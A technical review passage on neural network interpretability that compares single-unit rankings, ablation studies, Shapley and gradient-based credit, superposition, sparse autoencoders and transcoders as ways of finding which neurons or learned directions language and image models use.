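With more than two labels, the two rankings can differ, because explained variance depends on squared differences and the probe-free score depends on absolute differences. For example, with three equally common labels, a unit with averages of 0, 0 and 3 has a score of 6 and an explained variance of 2. A unit with averages of 0, 1.6 and 3.2 has a higher score, 6.4, but a lower explained variance, about 1.7.

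Antverg and Belinkov's results are therefore evidence that raw explained variance can help find units a model uses. But raw explained variance is only the variance due to one feature, not the unit's total variance. An outlier unit with very large variance would rank low for grammatical number if its average were the same for singular and plural words. The results don't show that raw explained variance is better than R², since none of the three methods ranks units by R².

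The ranking also compares units for one feature at a time, so it works even for a feature that explains little of the layer's variance. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, it would find the units that carry the most variance from the hard feature, even though the easy feature explains far more of the layer's variance. It would not show which of the two features matters more to the output.

The shift may also favour the probe-free ranking. Each unit moves in proportion to its difference in averages, and the top-ranked units have the largest coefficients, so ranking units by this difference gives the longest possible shift for a given number of units. Some of that ranking's success may come from moving the activations further rather than from choosing units the model uses more. Comparing the rankings with shifts of equal length would separate these explanations.

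Antverg and Belinkov report that the probe-free ranking caused more errors of other kinds, and conclude that it also tends to select units the model uses for other attributes. A longer shift could also explain some of these errors.

### Selective units in image networks

Researchers had already disagreed about whether units that clearly encode something matter to image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of images:

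selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b),

where a is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and b is its average on all other classes. A rectified unit scores 1 if it responds only to one class and 0 if its average is the same for every class. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and measured the effect on the network's error.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

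Selectivity has the same form as the fractional task variance from the twenty-task network, and it also ignores a unit's scale. A unit that averages 0.02 on dogs and 0 on everything else has a selectivity of 1, while a unit that averages 10 on dogs and 5 on everything else has a selectivity of 1/3. But if a tenth of the images show dogs, the first unit's raw explained variance is 0.000036 and the second's is 2.25. Selective units with low activations may therefore account for part of the weak relationship. The researchers found similar results with mutual information, which also doesn't depend on a unit's scale.

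They set units to zero because setting them to their average did more damage. Sun and colleagues later found the opposite for massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. The results may differ because many rectified units are off for most images, so their usual value is zero rather than their average.

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can hide large losses on individual classes. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

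For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class but less damage overall. Morcos and colleagues had also found the smaller overall effect. Because the worst-affected class is picked from 365, its drop is likely to look substantial partly by chance. But the affected classes also matched what the units responded to, which chance would not explain. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

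Selectivity was still only weakly related to the largest loss in any class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, gives a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

Removing a unit from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that changed how selective the units became. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results show that networks don't need class selectivity and that learning it can sometimes impair them. In a follow-up, reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to naturally occurring image corruptions.

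This is consistent with the result for the bed unit, because a trained network can depend on a selective unit even if different training would have produced an equally good network without one. The same is true of language models' outlier units.

### Redundant and complementary units

A unit can look unimportant when it is removed alone because another unit encodes the same information. Suppose two units are both copies of H, and the network predicts H from the sign of their sum. The table compares this pair with h₁ and h₂ from the three-unit layer, where the network predicts H from the sign of h₂ − (2/3)h₁. Removed units are set to zero.

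| Units kept | Accuracy with two copies of H | Accuracy with h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| First only | 100% | 50% |
| Second only | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Removing either copy of H alone doesn't lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 50 points, so testing the units separately understates their importance. Removing either h₁ or h₂ alone lowers the score by 50 points, so their separate losses add up to 100 points, although the two units together contribute only 50.

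Zhou and colleagues also removed units from their scene network in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues measured how much of this redundancy extends across a whole layer. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the units in the penultimate layer and trained a linear probe on those units with a different set of images. With a random 20% of a ResNet50's 2,048 units, the probe sorted small photographs into ten classes with an accuracy within 5% of that achieved with the whole layer.

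Suppose every unit in a layer is H, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 4. H explains only 20% of any single unit's variance. The average of k units has a noise variance of 4/k, so H explains k/(k + 4) of the average's variance. That is 83% for 20 units, 98% for 200 and 99.8% for all 2,048. Almost any 200 units are enough to estimate H closely, and losing one makes no noticeable difference.

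Real layers are less uniform, and the number of units needed depends on the task. The ResNet50 could keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy with 10% of the units on the ten-class task, but needed 80% of them to distinguish 102 kinds of flower. Redundancy also decreased considerably when the researchers made the layer narrower and retrained the network. They warn that using a subset of units can increase the differences in accuracy between classes, which average accuracy would not show.

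A random set of k units did about as well as the layer's k largest principal components when k was large enough. Nanda and colleagues suggest that many random subsets capture roughly as much of the layer's variation as any k dimensions can. Components with little variance may still matter, as they did for the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' work.

Durrani and colleagues found signs of the same redundancy in language models. When the probe predicted a word's syntactic role from BERT's activations, it was 71.1% accurate with a random 20% of the units and 75.1% accurate with the top 20%. The difference had been far larger for parts of speech. They did not retrain the probe after zeroing the other units, so a low score doesn't show that the remaining units lack the information. When they retrained the part-of-speech probe on the top 400 of BERT's 9,984 units, it was 95.9% accurate, almost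 as good as with all of them.

These results concern what a new probe can recover. They don't show that the original network could keep working with only those units, because its output weights were trained on the whole layer.

### Credit from removing units in combination

The Shapley value can divide a network's performance between units, as it divides variance between features, by averaging each unit's contribution over the orders in which units could join the network. Both copies of H in the table get 25 points, because whichever joins first adds 50 and the other adds 0. h₁ and h₂ also get 25 points each, because whichever joins second adds 50. The shares add up to the right total in both cases, but they don't distinguish interchangeable units from units that work only together.

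Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues recognise this limit in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) and recommend studying pairs of units to detect such relationships. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the units, because even a small layer has too many orderings to try.

They tested it on networks with 200 hidden units that read handwritten digits. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to 50%, and removing the other 160 reduced it slightly. The networks trained with the penalty therefore relied on fewer units.

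They also compared each unit's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The two were almost uncorrelated in unpenalised networks with up to about 50 hidden units, but the correlation was higher in larger networks and in those with a penalty, especially one on absolute weights. Large weights can therefore be a reasonable guide to a unit's importance in one network but useless in another trained on the same task.

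The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Dixit and colleagues also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. With 1,000 sampled orders, the analysis took almost nine days on one graphics processor. A single layer of such a model has thousands of units, so treating each one separately would require far more computation.

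### Credit from following the gradient

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced, gives credit without removing any units. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. At each step, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that unit, and it adds up the results:

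conductance of unit i = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hᵢ)(dhᵢ/dα) dα.

Here F is the output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. By the chain rule, the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline.

Following the whole path matters when an output levels off. Let a unit be h = 2x and the output F = min(h, 1), with a baseline of x = 0 and a real input of x = 1. At the real input, a small change in h has no effect on F, so multiplying the activation by the gradient gives the unit no credit. Conductance gives it 1, the whole change in the output, because h did affect F during the first half of the path. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print max instead of min in their version of this example, but only min levels off.)

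The researchers compared conductance with the effect of removing single filters from an image network. Over 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with that effect, while the size of a filter's activation had a correlation of 0.07. When filters were chosen by conductance, removing an average of 3.7 out of 5,484 was enough to change the network's prediction for an image. In a network that judged whether reviews were positive or negative, the correlation for conductance was 0.88, but many more filters influenced each prediction.

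Multiplying activation by gradient gave even higher correlations, 0.92 and 0.99. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this partly an artefact, because removing one filter is similar to measuring a gradient. Agreement with single ablations is also an imperfect standard if those ablations understate the importance of redundant units.

Averaging conductance over many inputs can also hide a unit's importance. With the output h₂ − (2/3)h₁ and a baseline of zero, h₁ has a conductance of −2E and h₂ has one of 2E + H. Over all inputs with H = +1, the average is 0 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, even though accuracy falls to 50% without h₁.

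In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) kept the contributions for every input instead of averaging them immediately. Using 50,000 images, they calculated how much each channel (one filter's output across the whole image) in selected layers of a ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the top-scoring class. Contributions were spread over fewer channels per image than activations were, and a highly active channel could lower the predicted class's score.

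They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its input from a large set of learned patterns, with only a few active at a time. They call the resulting groups of channels modes. These modes matched image classes better than modes learned from activations, especially in intermediate layers. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to disable a class when they chose the channels by contribution instead of activation.

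The autoencoder may miss small contributions, for the same reason that Fel and colleagues' directions may miss features with little variance. The modes also include only positive contributions. In the example with h₁ and h₂, the modes would credit only h₂ when E and H are both +1, and only h₁ when E is −1 and H is +1, although the correct answer requires both units in both cases. Melander and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer too, but removing the selected units worked less well there than in the convolutional networks. For large language models, they have so far analysed only how the method scales.

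## Single neurons against learned directions in language models

The rankings by Antverg and Belinkov scored units one at a time for a single feature. A language model probably represents far more features than any of its layers has units, so most features can't have a unit to themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions. The features then lie along overlapping directions, and researchers have trained large auxiliary networks to find those directions. Several results from 2026 suggest that in one part of a language model, single neurons work about as well as the learned directions.

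### Three features in two units

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two units can represent all three if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present, so

h₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2,
h₂ = (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃).

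Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), and each unit has a variance of 1.5p(1 − p).

| Unit | Variance share | R² for x₁ | R² for x₂ | R² for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| h₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Layer | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The layer handles all three features identically, although by these numbers h₁ is mostly an x₁ unit and h₂ is a mixed unit. Rotating the directions by 120 degrees would put another feature in x₁'s place on h₁.

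A later layer can recover feature i by taking the dot product of wᵢ with the activations h and applying a rectifier, which gives max(0, wᵢ·h). If only x₁ is present, the three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the rectifier removes the two negative ones. If x₁ and x₂ are both present, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come out at half their size. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activations are all zero, as if no feature were present. These errors are called interference.

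Interference matters less when the features are rarer. With p = 0.05, at most one feature is present on 99.3% of inputs, and the rectified sums predict each feature with an R² of 0.97. With p = 0.5, the same sums have an R² of only 0.25. The best linear regression from both units to a feature has an R² of 2/3 in either case. The values in the table don't depend on p either, so they can't be used to tell whether a later layer can recover the features.

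### When networks pack features together

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two units and recover them with a rectifier. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

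Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to the sum for each neighbour. This interference is positive, so a rectifier can remove it only with the help of a negative offset. Larger layers have more room for features because, although a layer of n units has only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favourable case as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

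Mixed units alone don't prove superposition. The three-unit layer from the beginning has a mixed unit, 2E + H, although it has more units than features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which mixing arises from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparse activity. It also cites an analysis in which the less important features tend to share units when limited capacity is used optimally. If trained networks follow that pattern, a feature with little effect on the loss is the least likely to have its own neuron. According to a comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a direction may also look like a mixture because it represents a single concept that people don't recognise.

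The researchers who built the toy models caution that it is very unclear which of their results extend to real networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, offer some evidence from a trained image network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the result. Adding the pictures' pixels instead did not work. This is evidence that features combine by addition, but it doesn't show that there are more features than units. Klindt and colleagues also argue that if features are sparse and the network preserves them, a suitable algorithm can recover them even when there are fewer units than features. Their argument assumes that a definite set of underlying variables generates the data, which they acknowledge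 is controversial.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

Sparse probing measures how many neurons a probe needs to predict a feature. It trains a probe limited to a few neurons, then repeats this with more. If one neuron predicts the feature almost as well as the whole layer, that neuron may represent only that feature. Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2023. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that this work showed a few neurons are often enough to read out a concept, and that it encouraged the view that mixed neurons are combinations of underlying features.

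However, a feature that one neuron predicts well may still share that neuron with other features. In the two-unit layer with p = 0.05, a probe that checks whether h₁ exceeds 1/4 is wrong about x₁ only when all three features are present, so it is 99.99% accurate. Checking whether h₂ is above 1/4 detects x₂, and checking whether it is below −1/4 detects x₃, each with 99.75% accuracy. Always answering "absent" would be 95% accurate for each feature. A single neuron therefore predicts each feature well, even though the three features share two neurons.

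Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar discrepancy with 1,500 two-word phrases. Probes on a language model's neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that a random example with the phrase scored higher than one without it 98.8% of the time. But the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the phrase. For features that a separate network had learned from the same model, the text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

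### One neuron in several collections of text

A unit's strongest examples can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets or cases.

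The researchers repeated this with four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the strongest examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the strongest-example sets for single units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

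One cause is that each collection occupies its own region of the layer's activation space. Another is that sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content, so the sentences furthest along any direction often share a theme, as the top images for random directions did in image networks. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some relations that held within a collection. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased for 27.0% of unit-word pairs, and in one of the Wikipedia collections for 22.7%. Only 7.4% of pairs did so in both, compared with about 6% expected if the two groups were unrelated.

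R² depends on the data in the same way. H explains all the variance of 2E + H in a collection of texts where E never changes, and E explains all of it in a collection where H never changes. Both results are correct, but each describes the unit on a particular set of inputs.

Strong activations also cover only part of what an explanation should predict. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets. The images that activate it most all show animals, so "animal" scores as well as "pet" on those images, although many other animals don't activate the unit. They tested 18 measures of explanation quality by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or adding false ones. Only five measures reliably gave the altered concept a lower score. One was correlation, whose square is the R² of a regression on one feature. The difference in average activation failed, although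 Antverg and Belinkov's most effective ranking for changing outputs was based on it. Removing half the labels barely changes a concept's average activation, so this measure is poor at comparing explanations of one unit, even if it is good at comparing units for one feature.

The 768 BERT units in this experiment are coordinates of the layer's final output. They don't come directly after a rectifier or similar function, so the result has limited bearing on neurons that do.

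### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions. It takes a layer's activations h and computes a longer list of numbers f, called latents, from which it reconstructs the activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the first step in a standard form. With simpler symbols, the two steps are

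f = g(W(h − b) + c),
ĥ = Df + b,

where g is a nonlinear function such as the rectifier, and W, D, b and c are learned. Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and each latent is the amount of that direction to add. One common training loss is

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents, and λ sets its strength. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

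The penalty makes the latents match features. In the two-unit layer, four latents for the positive and negative parts of h₁ and h₂ reconstruct every input exactly, but they only copy the units. Three latents along w₁, w₂ and w₃ make errors when two features are present. But when x₂ is present alone, the copies add up to 1/2 + √3/2, or about 1.37, while the single latent along w₂ is 1. A suitable penalty therefore favours the three features over an exact reconstruction.

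An autoencoder's variance explained is the pooled R² of a layer, with the reconstruction as the prediction:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/V.

Many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus R², so an FVU above 1 corresponds to a negative R². With p = 0.05, the three latents reconstruct the two-unit layer with an FVU of about 0.01.

Variance explained is a pooled R², so it equals the average of the units' R² values, weighted by each unit's variance. In the earlier layer of 768 units, one outlier had 93% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduced the outlier exactly and predicted the mean for the other 767 units would have an FVU of only 0.07.

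### What a squared error can miss

Lampinen and colleagues worried that autoencoders would overlook features like the hard one in their perceptron. The loss shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature is present alone, contributing d along a direction of length 1. The autoencoder sets its latent f to minimise

(d − f)² + λf,

which gives f = d − λ/2, or 0 if d is smaller than λ/2. Two features with a tenfold gap in variance, and otherwise alike, might have sizes of 3.2 and 1. With λ = 2, the stronger feature gets a latent of 2.2 and the weaker one gets none, even if an output depends on it.

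Keeping the k largest latents removes this fixed threshold, but a weak feature may still be dropped whenever k stronger ones are present. Limiting the total number of latents has a similar effect. In the three-unit layer, an autoencoder with a single signed latent would reconstruct the activations best by copying the first principal component, which is almost entirely E. It would explain 89% of the variance but lose nearly all information about H.

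The most direct test would be to train an autoencoder on a network with a known hard feature, such as the parity perceptron, and check whether any latent follows that feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the closest evidence, comparing what helps reconstruction with what preserves a model's predictions. They studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input.

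The researchers kept only the most active neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and added a learned linear correction to the output. They replaced the layer with either these corrected neurons or a transcoder, and used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how much the model's predictions changed. The neurons changed the predictions less than the transcoder did but had a much higher FVU. Further corrections lowered the neurons' FVU without improving the predictions. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

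This shows that a lower squared error need not mean a better account of what the model uses, but it doesn't show that transcoders miss weak features, so it supports only half of the argument. The neurons did badly on both measures without the correction, which the researchers trained partly to reduce KL divergence. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from that training.

### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

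The neurons in this comparison are in the feed-forward network, or MLP, of a transformer layer. The MLP reads a token's residual stream, computes a longer list of numbers using a nonlinear function, and multiplies that list by a weight matrix to produce an update for the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer list. As with the rectified units earlier, the nonlinear function acts on the neurons separately, so the network can't freely rotate their axes. The architecture gives no such special status to the axes of the MLP's output or the residual stream, which come after the weight matrix.

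Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies of circuits, the small parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, had compared autoencoders with MLP outputs. They added the neurons themselves to the comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The task was to match a verb to its subject, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They paired each sentence with one whose subject differed in grammatical number. They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs per template for choosing neurons and 40 for testing.

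Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one. To test a set of neurons C, they fixed all the others at their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where "none" means that every neuron is fixed and "all" means the intact model. They also did the reverse, fixing C and leaving the others free, and called the same ratio completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Fixing neurons at their averages instead of zero keeps any constants that later layers need.

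The researchers first ranked neurons by integrated gradients, a method related to conductance that tracks a neuron's activation as it changes from one sentence's value to its partner's. With this ranking, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents. The researchers closed the remaining gap by switching to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones frozen at their values for the current sentence. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

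Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 is a very small fraction. However, the 200 are pairs of a neuron and a position in the sentence, so the same neuron at two positions counts twice. The autoencoders came from a public collection, and better ones might do better. In tests with two Gemma models, neurons had a similar advantage over MLP outputs and gave results close to those of autoencoders.

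They then traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

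A circuit can be sparse even if its neurons respond to more than one thing. The two sentences in an agreement pair differ only in number, so any difference in a neuron's activation between them must come from number. A neuron that also responds to dates or chemical names would look just as useful as one that responds only to number. The agreement results show that few neurons matter for this task, but not what those neurons do in other texts. Arora and colleagues say that even for one task, a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

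### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and learned features work equally well, they may partly be the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the weights of transcoder features with those of single neurons. In modern language models, an MLP neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they treated each sign as a separate neuron. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a high cosine similarity, usually above 0.6 or 0.7, to those of one neuron.

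Neuron features were common in the later layers of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and much rarer in the early layers. They were a minority of each transcoder's features but activated more than ten times as often as the others. In late layers of the Gemma 3 family, they made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of activations for the smallest model, and 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of activations for the largest.

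The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest transcoder had a close match in the other run. In one type of transcoder, features that didn't match neurons stayed close to their random starting weights, which helps explain why they differed between runs. But over half of the features that recurred in the largest transcoder matched no single neuron, so a feature can be stable without matching a neuron.

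A further test compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, with the real layer's. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, and the other features alone gave about 0.05. The neuron features therefore account for most of the agreement, but even the complete transcoder matched the layer's local behaviour poorly.

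Not all transcoders have a high share of neuron features. In those the researchers trained to compare runs, neuron features made up only 13% to 25% of activations. The count also depends on the thresholds and training method. The researchers' data are mostly English, and the 13 public transcoders all come from models in which every neuron processes every token. The researchers report similar patterns in models that route tokens to different experts, but describe that work as preliminary.

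The neurons also did not keep a single meaning throughout their range. In an automated test, their strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder features, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range of activations. For a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons with mixed meanings, while the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded more specifically to the colour. A learned direction may therefore be easier to interpret even when the neurons explain the model's predictions more faithfully.

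### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Circuit studies usually begin with a task that a researcher has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for reusable groups without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and scored every neuron at the last position by

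|h × ∂ log P/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the model's preferred next token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked those that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided the linked neurons into groups, called communities, of up to 128.

Each community had to pass three tests on new prompts, all measured by KL divergence:

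1. Setting the community to zero must change the prediction substantially (at least 0.7).
2. Setting all the MLP neurons in the tested layers to zero must also change it by at least 0.7.
3. Keeping the community while setting the others in those layers to zero must largely preserve it (at most 0.2).

The researchers left 17 neurons on in the second and third tests because those neurons were important on more than a fifth of prompts.

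One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only those six and four of the exempt neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of just 0.053.

Removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction on a sample of 100 prompts, although one of them alone could produce most of the group's effect. Such redundancy makes single ablations understate a unit's importance. In another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

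For 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure fell to 3.3% when one community had to account for at least 12 layers together. A community that passes explains only some layers' contributions to the prediction, not the whole computation. Most of the communities the researchers classified completed common phrases or suppressed particular words, and only 3.7% dealt with retrieval or calculation.

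Shilov and colleagues say the method may miss communities because it uses only the last position in each prompt, and because each division of the neurons puts a neuron in just one group. The remaining prompts could therefore depend on small groups the method missed, or on computations spread over many neurons. The tests also set neurons to zero rather than to their average values, so a community might seem necessary partly because later layers depend on its usual level of activity.

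### Features without a fixed number

Comparing neurons with directions assumes that the network has a definite set of features for them to match. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. The researchers prefer the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. It works best if networks converge on the same features as they get larger.

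Continuous quantities make such a list hard to define. Suppose two units represent an angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), with all angles equally common, like the ring of remembered directions in the twenty-task network. An autoencoder could divide the ring into k equal sectors and reconstruct every point as its sector's average. Its variance explained would be

(sin(π/k)/(π/k))²,

which is 81% for four sectors, 95% for eight and 99% for 16. More latents always explain more variance, but no number of sectors is the correct number of features. The number found depends on the size of the autoencoder.

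Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar case in a real model, Gemma 3 4B, where some neurons respond most strongly at different distances from the start of a line of text. Of the eight transcoder features with a clear peak, seven followed the response of a single neuron. But both the neurons and the features divide a continuous position into overlapping ranges, and a different network could divide it at different points.

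Some of what a model has learned may not appear as a varying activation. For example, a fixed offset in the output weights could make a model avoid a word in every context. This offset would affect all the model's predictions, but no neuron or direction would vary with it, so it would explain none of the hidden layer's variance.
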